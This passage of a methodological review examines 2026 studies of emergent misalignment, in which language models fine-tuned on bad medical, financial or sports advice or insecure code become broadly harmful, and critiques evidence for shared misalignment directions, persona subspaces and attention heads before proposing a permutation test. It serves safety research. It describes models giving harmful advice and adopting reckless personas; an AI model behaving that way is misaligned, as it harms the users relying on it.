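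| Study | Base model | Pair of organisms | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical, financial and sports, all pairs | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| | | Legal and security advice | 0.81 |
| | | Medical with legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| | | Medical and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
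| | | Medical and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |
| | Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical, trained by two groups | 0.853 |
| | | Financial and sports | 0.746 |
| | | Profanity and malicious data | 0.412 |
| | | Medical and profanity | −0.235 |

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that format matters more than subject. Bad medical advice and a taste for bad music have little in common, but the directions from organisms trained on them had a cosine of 0.80. When the medical advice was rewritten as code, the resulting organism's direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Some of that drop may be noise, because changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and a direction estimated from fewer misaligned answers would be less accurate. But noise pulls a cosine towards zero, so it probably doesn't explain why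 the aesthetic-code pair had a negative cosine at every layer.

Organisms with similar harm directions can still describe themselves differently. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled. The medical organism almost always chose the misaligned description, while the legal and security organisms always chose the aligned one. Yet the medical organism's harm direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with the harm directions of the other two. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned.

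The cosines between the models' harm directions have no chance baseline, and the choice of questions may partly explain them. If questions about dangerous activities draw more harmful answers from every model, each model's harm direction will partly encode the topic of danger. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same question would remove this effect.

Hunter concludes that there are three independent mechanisms, one medical, one for risky finance and sports, and one for profanity and malice, but the draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component. The cosine between the two medical organisms, 0.853, serves as an upper reference, and the cosine between the financial and sports organisms is 87% of it. The low cosines are harder to interpret because Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered best, and these layers varied slightly. Hunter's finding that medical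 and financial misalignment are separate also conflicts with the results on Qwen and Olmo, where these directions were similar. The base model or the choice of layers could explain the disagreement.

The steering results don't support full independence either. Vectors from the profanity and malicious organisms were 57–64% effective on the medical, financial and sports organisms, but vectors from those three were only 12–15% effective on the profanity and malicious organisms. A vector can therefore strongly affect an organism's behaviour even if it has a low cosine with that organism's own direction. Steering with random vectors of equal length would help show whether the profanity vectors carry misalignment or just disrupt the models.

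### Shifts on training and evaluation prompts

Fine-tuning also changes how a model represents a prompt before it begins to answer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested whether the representations of prompts outside the training data shift in the same directions as those of the training prompts. It compared the two sets within each fine-tuned model, so its results concern how misalignment spreads within one model, not whether separately fine-tuned models share directions.

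They reconstructed the shift on each evaluation prompt from the average shift on training prompts and the 128 main directions of the training shifts. For activations at the last prompt token, the reconstructions had cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts. The 128 directions are 2.5% of those available, so random directions would do much worse. But much of the match may come from the average shift, and a harmless fine-tune could produce a similar result.

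Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evaluation prompts that resemble the training prompts shift more predictably. At layer 32, they measured what share of each evaluation prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts. This share explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the prompt's shift, compared with 3% when they used 128 random directions.

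That control was almost certain to predict little, because a random 128-dimensional subspace captures nearly the same share of every prompt and the small remaining differences are accidental. The main directions of prompts from an unrelated dataset would be a harder test. If those predicted the shifts nearly as well, the result would reflect directions that are strong in most text rather than a link to the harmful training data.

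### What a random direction controls for

An experiment with four small models shows that interventions still need random directions as a control. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on insecure code. Each model's direction was its average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before. Syed measured behaviour by counting how many of 115 answers contained code or references to insecure code.

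Subtracting Qwen's own direction lowered this number from 70 to 32, while random directions of the same length had little effect. Syed then used a linear map to translate Gemma's direction into Qwen's activation space. Subtracting the translated direction lowered the number from 70 to 27, but random directions as long as the translated one achieved at least half of that reduction, so the drop is not strong evidence that the two families share a direction. Six translations between families had a substantial effect, and all six failed at least one such control. The translated vectors may have been long enough to disrupt the model whichever way they pointed.

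The secure-code control in this study is less convincing. Syed reports that the secure-code fine-tune had an effect size of 0.0 and that a classifier could not tell its activations from those of the original model. An exact zero is suspicious because almost any fine-tune moves the average activation a little, and an adapter that failed to load would give the same result.

A random-direction control rules out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would have worked, but the misalignment direction might still matter only because it has a broad influence on the model. In a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, a random direction accounts for about 0.02% of the variation on average. If a misalignment direction accounts for 5%, ablating it removes about 250 times as much, and the model's behaviour may change for that reason alone. Better controls would be directions that account for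 a similar share of the variation, such as the difference between two kinds of harmless answer.

The direction may also encode style, and a direction for bluntness would easily outperform random directions. Ruling this out requires comparing answers that differ in harmfulness but match in style.

A related problem arises when one model writes all the answers. Haseeb and Tahir used the same pairs of answers for all three of their organisms, and the medical organism had written both answers in every pair. Any quirk that distinguishes its misaligned answers from its aligned ones therefore becomes part of all three directions. Comparing these directions with random ones would not reveal the problem, however many were used, because random directions don't contain the quirk.

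### Tracing the direction to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether their three organisms rely on the same attention heads. They ran the original model and an organism on the same 50 prompts. They then replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the same head's output in the organism, and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the organism's misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads per organism, 16 in each of the 23 earlier layers (numbered from 0).

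Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 ranked in the top five for every organism. Each pair of organisms shared seven of their top ten heads.

Suppose each organism's top five were a random choice from N heads. A given head would be in all three sets with probability (5/N)³, so the expected number of common heads is

N × (5/N)³ = 125/N²

For 368 heads, the expected number of common heads is 0.0009. However, every top-five head was in layers 17 to 22, perhaps because later heads have a more direct effect on layer 23. Counting only the 96 heads in those six layers raises the expected number to 0.014, and the chance of finding three common heads is then about 5 in 100 million.

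This calculation assumes that every competing head is equally likely to rank in the top five, just as the isotropic null assumes that every direction is equally likely. But a few heads might respond strongly to any fine-tuning. If each organism's top five were chosen at random from the same seven heads, the expected number in common would be 125/49, or about 2.6, so finding three would be unremarkable.

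The three rankings are also not fully independent. All three organisms started from the same model and used the same optimizer seed, and the tests used the same answer pairs and layer. If the shared answers make the three misalignment directions similar, heads that write along one will tend to write along the others.

### Replacing five heads

Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the selected heads affect behaviour. While an organism generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads that matched the top five in the number of heads per layer.

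| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged organism | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In each organism, the selected heads did better than all ten random sets. The answers also remained coherent, so model breakdown does not explain the drop in rates. The evidence is weakest for the medical organism, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. All the rates come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. With ten random sets, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/11 per organism.

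The random heads match the selected heads by layer, but replacing them may undo less of the fine-tuning. The selected heads ranked highest because the organism's versions moved the original model's activations most towards the misalignment direction, while many random heads may have changed very little. Undoing more of any harmful fine-tune should reduce misalignment more. A fairer control would use heads whose outputs changed just as much but in other directions.

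Each replacement also included two heads that were not common to all three organisms, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the shared heads. To isolate it, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of only the three shared heads from one organism to another. They measured how much more probable a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one in the receiving organism. On average, the transplanted outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of the organism's own heads. This suggests that the heads have similar effects in all three organisms, at least on answers written by the medical one. A transplant from a harmless fine-tune would show how much of the effect depends on misalignment.

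The shared heads may also behave differently from the original model's only because their inputs changed. A head's output depends on what earlier layers compute, so it can differ without any important change to the head's own weights. The experiment therefore shows a shared effect in the activations, but not that training made the same weight update in each model organism.

### The missing benign ranking

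Haseeb and Tahir had a fourth organism, trained on good medical advice. When they replaced the five heads in it that ranked highest in the medical organism, its relative preference for misaligned answers barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, so the replacement doesn't push every model towards aligned answers. They did not rank the fourth organism's own heads, so their results don't show whether the same heads would rank highest after harmless training.

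Work on ordinary tasks suggests they might. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. Removing the selected components generally hurt performance more than removing random sets of the same size and type, so the selected components passed the kind of control Haseeb and Tahir used. But with one of the two search methods, removing the components selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

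In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. Selections of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Shared heads are therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than shared neurons would be.

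A benign organism is a useful comparison only if its training did not misalign it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), 104 models trained on matched harmless answers had an average misalignment shift of −0.023. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral trained on secure code, reached 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. Haseeb and Tahir's benign organism gave no misaligned answers in a pilot of 112, so it appears suitable. Ranking its 368 heads against the medical misalignment direction would require no new training. If the same three heads ranked highest, they would recur because of fine-tuning on advice, whether the advice was good or bad.

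## A persona subspace and three misaligned organisms

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and used it to realign others. Nadaf extracted a subspace from the original chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning, and tested whether misaligned models depend on it. The experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the published organisms trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf concludes that harmful fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already had, meaning a representation of the kind of author who is writing. The interventions support part of this conclusion. The overlap figures are harder to interpret because they are far higher than for random directions but not unusually high compared with some closer controls.

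### Extracting a persona from the original model

Nadaf extracted one subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The procedure uses 12 user prompts per domain and trains nothing:

1. Generate one answer to each prompt under a neutral system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation).
2. Run the model over that answer twice, once with a system prompt that describes the writer as reckless and harmful, and once with one that describes the writer as cautious and helpful.
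3. At each layer from 12 to 35, average the residual stream over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract the cautious average from the reckless one.
4. Stack the 12 × 24 = 288 differences and keep the four strongest directions.

The answer is identical in both runs, so the differences cannot come from its wording, as they can with most misalignment directions.

The system prompts still differ. The persona prompts share one sentence template and change only the description of the writer, so some of the similarity between domains may come from the model representing similar instructions, whatever the answer is about. Using differently worded descriptions in each domain would test this.

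### Persona, style and topic

The persona subspaces of two domains overlap by 0.513 on average, and the six pairs range from 0.479 to 0.545. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured average is 657 times the overlap expected by chance.

Most of that ratio comes from the width of the stream. If the differences could lie only in ten equally strong directions, random subspaces would overlap by 4/10 = 0.4, and the ratio would be 1.3. Ten is a plausible number, since Oskin found a participation ratio of about 10 in the middle layers of a smaller model.

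Nadaf extracted two other kinds of subspace in the same way, but did not compute a covariance-matched null. One kind comes from style prompts, which contrast registers such as formal and casual, and the other from topic prompts, which contrast subjects. Each kind uses 12 pairs of prompts per domain and has four directions.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of isotropic value | Typical angle | Overlap with persona core |
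|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 45° | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,026 | 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 583 | 50° | 0.097 |

The overlap for style and topic is also several hundred times the isotropic value, although neither is related to misalignment. The ratio of 657 therefore shows only that the model represents the persona contrast similarly across domains. In a permutation test, persona overlapped significantly more than topic but not significantly more than style.

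Nadaf argues that style has an unfair advantage because a formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code. That is reasonable, but a reckless writer may also look much the same in both. The overlap between domains cannot show whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace, which is the question that matters.

Nadaf built a shared core for each contrast by stacking the 16 directions from the four domains and keeping the strongest eight. The persona core overlaps the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. Both overlaps are far above the 0.0016 expected for random subspaces, so the cores are related, but they are below the 0.30 limit Nadaf set in advance. About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, which is the best evidence that the persona subspace is more than a writing style.

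An overlap of 0.182 with the style core does not rule out an important stylistic part in the persona differences, because the overlap counts all eight directions equally. In each domain, the strongest persona direction accounts for 43–50% of the differences' squared length (the reciprocal of the published stable ranks). Over eight directions, the overlap amounts to a total squared cosine of 1.46, and Nadaf notes that only the first one or two cosines are sizeable. The strongest persona direction could therefore lie almost entirely inside the style core. A better measure would be the share of the persona differences' squared length that falls in the style core.

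Two of the supporting figures are also weaker than they appear. The persona core captures 89–94% of each domain's subspace, but it would capture about half of each even if the subspaces were unrelated, because it consists of the best eight of 16 directions taken from them. Nadaf's chance level of 0.00078 does not account for this.

The other figure comes from a permutation test of the overlap between cores. Nadaf pooled the four persona subspaces with the four style subspaces and reassigned the labels. There are 70 ways to split eight subspaces into two groups of four, and swapping the groups leaves the overlap unchanged, so the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Nadaf's estimates from random relabellings, 0.0149 for style and 0.0089 for topic, are both below that minimum.

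### Agreement between the organisms

Nadaf next used the sharing index, which is on the scale of a cosine, to compare how training had shifted the three organisms' activations. Computed at 24 layers after removing a component common to the shifts, the index averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94.

| Comparison | Before removing the common component | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three organisms | 0.902 | 0.896 |
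| Random reference | 0.159 | 0.110 |
| Bare chance, 1/√5,120 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Harmless fine-tunes | Not measured | Not measured |

The index is 64 times bare chance but only eight times the random reference. Nadaf prefers the reference because removing a common component can make unrelated shifts look related. For example, take three perpendicular shifts u₁, u₂ and u₃ of equal length and subtract their average from each. The first becomes (2u₁ − u₂ − u₃)/3. The cosine between any two shifts changes from 0 to −1/2, so an index that ignored the sign would rise from 0 to 0.5.

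Nadaf must have removed something other than this average, since three vectors that add up to zero cannot all point the same way. The paper does not define the removed component. Removing it cannot explain the high reference either, because doing so lowered the reference from 0.159 to 0.110. Uneven variance is a more likely cause, since vectors spread evenly over only 40 directions have typical cosines of about 0.16.

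It is also unclear how Nadaf built the reference. Nadaf attributes it in the main text to "matched random adapters", without saying how they were generated or matched, but describes resampling the shifts to break their pairing in an appendix. These are different null models. Random adapters would show how much agreement arises from arbitrary weight changes to the same network. Resampled shifts would keep some properties of the real organisms. Neither would show how much agreement comes from ordinary training on requests for advice.

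The p-value for the index is about 0.0001, which is surprisingly small for a comparison of three organisms. Nadaf got it by treating the 24 layers as the units of analysis. For paired data, Nadaf's procedure randomly flips the signs of the differences between measured and reference values 10,000 times and counts how often the average difference is as large as the real one. The smallest p-value this can return is 1/10,001. With only three independent units, there would be eight sign patterns, and the smallest one-sided p-value would be 0.125.

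The layers are not independent, because a shift in the residual stream at layer 20 largely persists at layer 21. The test therefore shows that these three organisms agree more than the reference at nearly every layer, but it provides little evidence about whether a fourth would agree with them.

### The missing harmless fine-tunes

Chance does not plausibly explain an index of 0.90. But Nadaf did not compute the index for models trained on harmless data, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.90 is due to harmful advice and how much is due to fine-tuning on advice of any kind.

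Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that the second part could be large. Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of bad data from all four domains and another on a harmless mixture of the same size, which contained secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers. The bad mixture raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the harmless mixture raised it by 115.2, so about 90% of the rise did not require harmful data. Yet 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the bad mixture, compared with 1.0% after the harmless one. Comparing the harmless model's activation shift with those of the organisms would require no new training.

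Nadaf offers two further results as evidence that the organisms share one structure. Training on bad financial advice raised the misalignment margin on medical prompts by 51 nats, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial prompts by 11 nats. These are averages over 15 medical and 28 financial test items. Nadaf did not compare them with a harmless fine-tune, and in earlier runs even the educational control raised the average margin by 35 nats.

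The second result is that the four-domain mixture produced a rise of 128.2 nats, compared with the 115.6 Nadaf got by training a separate adapter on each domain and adding the weight updates. Nadaf infers that the domains reinforce one another during training. But on the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, the merged adapter was ahead by 9.2 nats. Training on four domains also didn't reliably produce a higher rate of misaligned answers than the single-domain average.

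### Removing and adding the persona subspace

The interventions use a version of the persona subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf fixed this version before training any of the models tested. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
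| Remove it from a finished organism's activations | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Add its leading direction to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Remove subspace from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Keep only that part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | – |

Nadaf found no misaligned answers among 2,100 over three training seeds when the persona subspace was removed. The result also held for bad sports advice, and the misalignment rate was only 0.024% after a second pass through the data. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, with a mean cosine of 0.565, so removing it might work by disrupting that character. But the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction before removing it.

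The random control shows that removing just any four directions would not have worked. But the persona subspace contains much more of the residual stream's squared length than a random one, and Nadaf acknowledges that the paper has no control matched for this. The random control is also a single subspace, reused for all three seeds.

The experiment also does not show that the subspace is specific to broad misalignment, because the model stopped giving the bad financial advice it was trained on. The share of on-topic answers that were bad fell from 90.2% to 0%. Nadaf points out that this result is not independent of the drop in broad misalignment, since both rates come from the same alignment score and anything that raises the score everywhere will lower both. After the intervention, the average score was 93.4 out of 100, close to the 95 that the original model received with a small random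 vector added. The intervention may have stopped the model from learning anything lasting from the bad advice.

Another possibility is that the model learned the bad advice, but in a form that works only with the projection in place. Nadaf removed the projection before testing, so the model received activations unlike those it had trained on. Testing it with the projection active would show whether the bad advice returned. Nadaf also has a set of prompts that measures whether a model can still write harmful characters on request, but did not use it on this model.

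Adding the leading persona direction to the original model can cause misalignment without any fine-tuning. The misalignment rate rose with the dose, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the next dose, only 4.7% were coherent. However, the direction comes from telling the model that the writer is reckless and harmful, so adding it may have much the same effect as that instruction. Fine-tuning could make an organism misaligned in some other way.

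Removing the subspace from a finished organism tests this more directly, because the organism came from another group and was not used to extract the subspace. The misalignment rate fell by 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%, while the random control had almost no effect. The organism's misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on the persona subspace, but most of it remained. Either it also depends on other directions, or removing these directions after training is less effective than removing them throughout training.

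### Why filtering the weight gradient had no effect

To filter the gradient, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the updates to the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. This stops training from making those matrices write directly along the persona directions. But they can still write along other directions, and later layers may convert that output into a persona shift. Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, which was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction it affected, may have worked this way.

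The organisms' weight updates are consistent with this account. About 0.3% of their squared length lies along the 12 persona directions, compared with the 0.23% that would lie, on average, along 12 random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The updates barely favour the persona subspace, even though the activation shifts agree closely with one another. When Nadaf deleted this component from each organism, broad misalignment did not fall more than the trained behaviour did.

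The comparison between activations and weights is inexact because the models in the activation experiment had adapters on seven types of matrix, while those in the gradient experiment had them on only two. The persona part of the gradient has some effect on misalignment, since a model trained with only that part still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. But this model gave bad financial advice less often than the unfiltered model (50.7% against 80.1%), so training was weaker overall.

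### The write core

Nadaf also built a subspace called the write core from the organisms' weight updates. It is a different subspace from the persona subspace, and Nadaf did not measure how much the two overlap.

For each organism, Nadaf collected the output directions of the adapters that write to the residual stream in layers 12–35 and kept the strongest four. The write core is the strongest eight of these 12 directions. This method always returns a "shared" core, even if the organisms have nothing in common. In that case, the core would still capture two thirds of the 12 directions. Nadaf does not report how much the three sets of directions overlap.

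The evidence that other fine-tunes use the core comes from one new model, trained on bad financial advice. On average, 17.1% of the squared length of its adapters' output matrices lay in the core, compared with the 0.16% expected by chance. But one of the three source organisms was also trained on bad financial advice, so the core contains directions from a very similar model. Ordinary fine-tunes also share output directions, as Altaf found with instructions, Wikipedia and code. A harmless fine-tune, or a harmful one from a fourth domain, would be a better test.

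Nadaf then repeated the training while preventing the adapters from writing into the core. As a control, a third run blocked eight random directions instead. All three runs used the same seed and batches.

| Run | Misalignment margin | Change | Margin for writing harmful characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −34.61 | – | 9.31 |
| Write core blocked | −35.15 | −0.541 | 3.50 |
| Random directions blocked | −34.76 | −0.149 | 9.56 |

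Blocking the write core lowered the misalignment margin 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions, but both changes are tiny. The published organisms raised the margin on the same test items by about 30 nats, so a reduction of 0.541 nats is roughly 2% of a typical organism's effect. Only slightly more than half of the items moved in the expected direction.

The one-sided p-value is 0.033 if all 195 test items count as independent, but many of them repeat a prompt with different answers. Averaging within the 75 distinct prompts gives a change of −0.647 and a p-value of 0.052. The second p-value is better because Nadaf treats the prompt as the proper unit elsewhere. Both p-values come from comparing the blocked run with the unconstrained run, so they don't show whether blocking the core had a larger effect than blocking random directions, which a claim about the core requires.

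The random control is also much milder than blocking the core, which removed about 100 times as much of the adapters' squared length. That difference alone might well explain why blocking the core had 3.6 times the effect. Blocking the core also did more damage, reducing the margin for writing villains' dialogue and similar text by 5.8 nats. It lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and Nadaf did not have the random run's answers judged.

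Finally, Nadaf found that the original model's predictions are about seven times as sensitive to movement along the write core as to movement along random weight directions. But fine-tuning changes weights to change predictions, so a core built from harmless fine-tunes might be just as sensitive. Nadaf acknowledges not running that comparison.

### One model and one recipe

All of Nadaf's measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA adapters. The organisms Nadaf trained use the same recipe as the published ones, with rank-32 adapters and a single pass through 6,000 examples, so they do not test whether the results hold under a different one. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt that found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models.

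Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide partial support with experiments on Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. This is the study in which LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations in opposite directions. When they transplanted a persona direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a misaligned model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%.

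One of their experiments also bears on the loss of the trained behaviour. Nadaf reports that they removed a persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune on insecure code, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction lowered the rate only to 4.4%. The model kept its narrow coding skill, so preventing broad misalignment need not erase what the data taught, although the starting rate was much lower than in Nadaf's experiment. The type of intervention matters too. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, instead of projecting the direction out, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51%.

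*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from four other open-weight models. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. These results make it less likely that persona-like representations matter only in Nadaf's model, but they do not reproduce the overlap between organisms or the effect of removing a subspace during training.

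The origin of the persona subspace is also unclear. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already had alignment training, which could have created or sharpened the contrast between reckless and cautious writers. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to their features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the subspace originating in pretraining, but extracting it from the base version of Nadaf's model would test that more directly.

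## A test design for claims of shared misalignment directions

Nadaf reported an agreement index, and Haseeb and Tahir found shared attention heads, but neither study includes a comparison with harmless fine-tunes. A study can make that comparison by training both harmful and harmless models in several domains and with several seeds.

### Training the models

The researcher picks n domains, such as medicine, finance and car repair. Each domain needs one set of prompts with two sets of answers, one harmful and one harmless. Fine-tuning separately on each set of answers with three seeds gives 6n runs, or 30 for five domains. All runs start from the same verified checkpoint and use the same recipe.

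The test compares only runs from different domains, since two runs on medical prompts could be alike because both are about medicine. Each domain should use a different LoRA initialization, because a shared one can create overlap by itself. The harmful and harmless runs of a matched pair can share an initialization, because the test never compares them with each other.

Independent initializations also hide some real similarity, so a tiny cosine doesn't show that two adapters learned different things. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, and the signed cosines between the adapters averaged 0.0066. That is nearly four times the value they calculate for adapters with identical gradients and independent, fixed A matrices.

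Adapters trained on the same model and task with different seeds can also have large cosines with each other. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.424 for such adapters, compared with 0.0002 for isotropic vectors. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) gives the same figure for repeated runs, and 0.014 for adapters trained on different tasks. A cosine of 0.01 could be large in one setting and negligible in another, so each study needs its own repeated runs for comparison.

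Before measuring similarity, the researcher should check that the harmful runs are misaligned and the harmless runs are not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that most open models do not develop misalignment consistently across seeds.

### Fixing the measurement in advance

The researcher should choose the layers, the number of directions k and the main measure before seeing any results. To compare activations, the researcher should run every model on the same texts and compute its direction as its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before. This subtraction gives the harmless models a direction too, and it cancels the part of the activations that comes from the wording of the texts.

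*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) also recommends deciding in advance what to average over. Here, the researcher would average over seeds, because a claim about shared directions is not about any particular seed. Results for different base models should stay separate, because averaging them could hide disagreements.

Choosing layers after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. Suppose each of 48 layers has a 5% chance of passing a test when the models share nothing. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass 91% of the time. Correlation between neighbouring layers lowers this figure, but it would normally stay above 5%.

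*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this can affect a prominent claim. Earlier work had reported that neural networks represent data more similarly as they grow. But deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search for a match, and wider ones have higher chance similarity. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the trend largely disappeared for measures of global similarity, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

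The bias from choosing and scoring layers on the same adapters is sometimes small. Pulici and colleagues correlated distances between adapters with distances between the articles used to train them. For the eight best layers, the correlation was 0.318 on the adapters used to choose those layers and 0.296 on other adapters.

Choosing individual weights can do much more damage. Take two unrelated updates whose entries x and y are independent Gaussian numbers, and keep only the entries where the signs agree. Every product xy is now positive, so the cosine becomes

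(E|x|)² / E[x²] = 2/π ≈ 0.64

A researcher makes this mistake by selecting weights that "changed the same way in both models" and then comparing the models on those weights. The researcher can avoid it by selecting the weights using some domains and measuring similarity on others.

### The comparisons to report

For each of the following, the researcher reports both the subspace overlap and the signed cosine.

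| Comparison | What can contribute to the similarity |
|---|---|
| Isotropic value | The number of dimensions |
| Structured null | Also the uneven variance of the model's activations or updates |
| Benign pairs | Also ordinary training on this kind of data |
| Misaligned–benign pairs | Also anything that harmful and harmless training have in common |
| Misaligned pairs | Also anything specific to harmful training |
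| Seed-to-seed pairs | Also the particular dataset, so this is an upper reference |

The researcher should always report both the similarity of the misaligned pairs and the seed-to-seed cosine. Dividing the first by the second shows how much of the possible similarity the pairs reach, but the researcher should do this only if the seed-to-seed cosine is clearly positive, because dividing by a value near zero can inflate the result. Li and Ni had this problem with a similar correction. They correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier, then applied a textbook formula that divides by the reliability of each measure. The formula returned correlations above 1 in magnitude for 70 of 100 image classes because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero.

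### Swapping the labels

Let hᵢ be the harmful run in domain i, bᵢ the harmless run, and s the similarity of two runs, averaged over seeds and matrices. The test statistic is

T = average of s(hᵢ, hⱼ) − average of s(bᵢ, bⱼ)

where both averages cover all pairs of different domains. T is positive if the misaligned models resemble one another more than the benign models do.

The null hypothesis is that the harmfulness of the answers does not affect similarity. If this is true, the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within a domain are arbitrary, and swapping them should not change T systematically. The researcher computes T for every possible combination of swaps. The p-value is the share of combinations in which T is at least as large as the observed value.

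With two possible labellings per domain, n domains have 2ⁿ combinations. The observed labelling is always one of them, so the one-sided p-value cannot be smaller than

1/2ⁿ

With three domains, the p-value cannot go below 1/8, or 0.125. The minimum is 0.063 with four domains and 0.031 with five. Organisms trained on medical, financial and sports advice therefore cannot give a significant result in this test, however similar they are and however many seeds are trained.

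T can also be written as the average of one contribution from each domain:

cᵢ = average over j ≠ i of [s(hᵢ, hⱼ) + s(hᵢ, bⱼ) − s(bᵢ, hⱼ) − s(bᵢ, bⱼ)]

Swapping the labels in domain i reverses the sign of cᵢ and leaves the other contributions unchanged. The p-value therefore reaches its minimum only if every domain's contribution is positive.

The unit of analysis is the training run, and runs that differ only in random seed count as one domain. Measurements across layers, matrices or prompts are repeated measurements of the same runs, so Nadaf's test over 24 layers does not meet this standard. Pairs of runs are not independent units either. The 150 adapters of Pulici and colleagues form 11,175 pairs, but each adapter appears in 149 of them.

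For the same reason, a swap must apply to every layer at once. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the correlation between neighbouring layers and give the wrong error rate. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses this rule to study the depth at which a network begins to represent protein pockets. A researcher who searched for the best layer must also repeat that search for every combination of swaps, as Gröger and colleagues recommend.

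With many domains, a random sample of K combinations is enough. Gröger and colleagues then use

p = (1 + number of sampled values at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1)

which counts the observed labelling and so can never return zero.

The test detects any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including a difference in style. A second harmless set, written in the same style as the harmful answers, would show whether style alone makes T positive.

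A dry run on harmless models can catch errors in the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. An equivalent check would be to take two harmless runs per domain, randomly label one "harmful", and repeat the whole analysis. Over many random labellings, the p-value should fall below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time.

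### A separate control for each model

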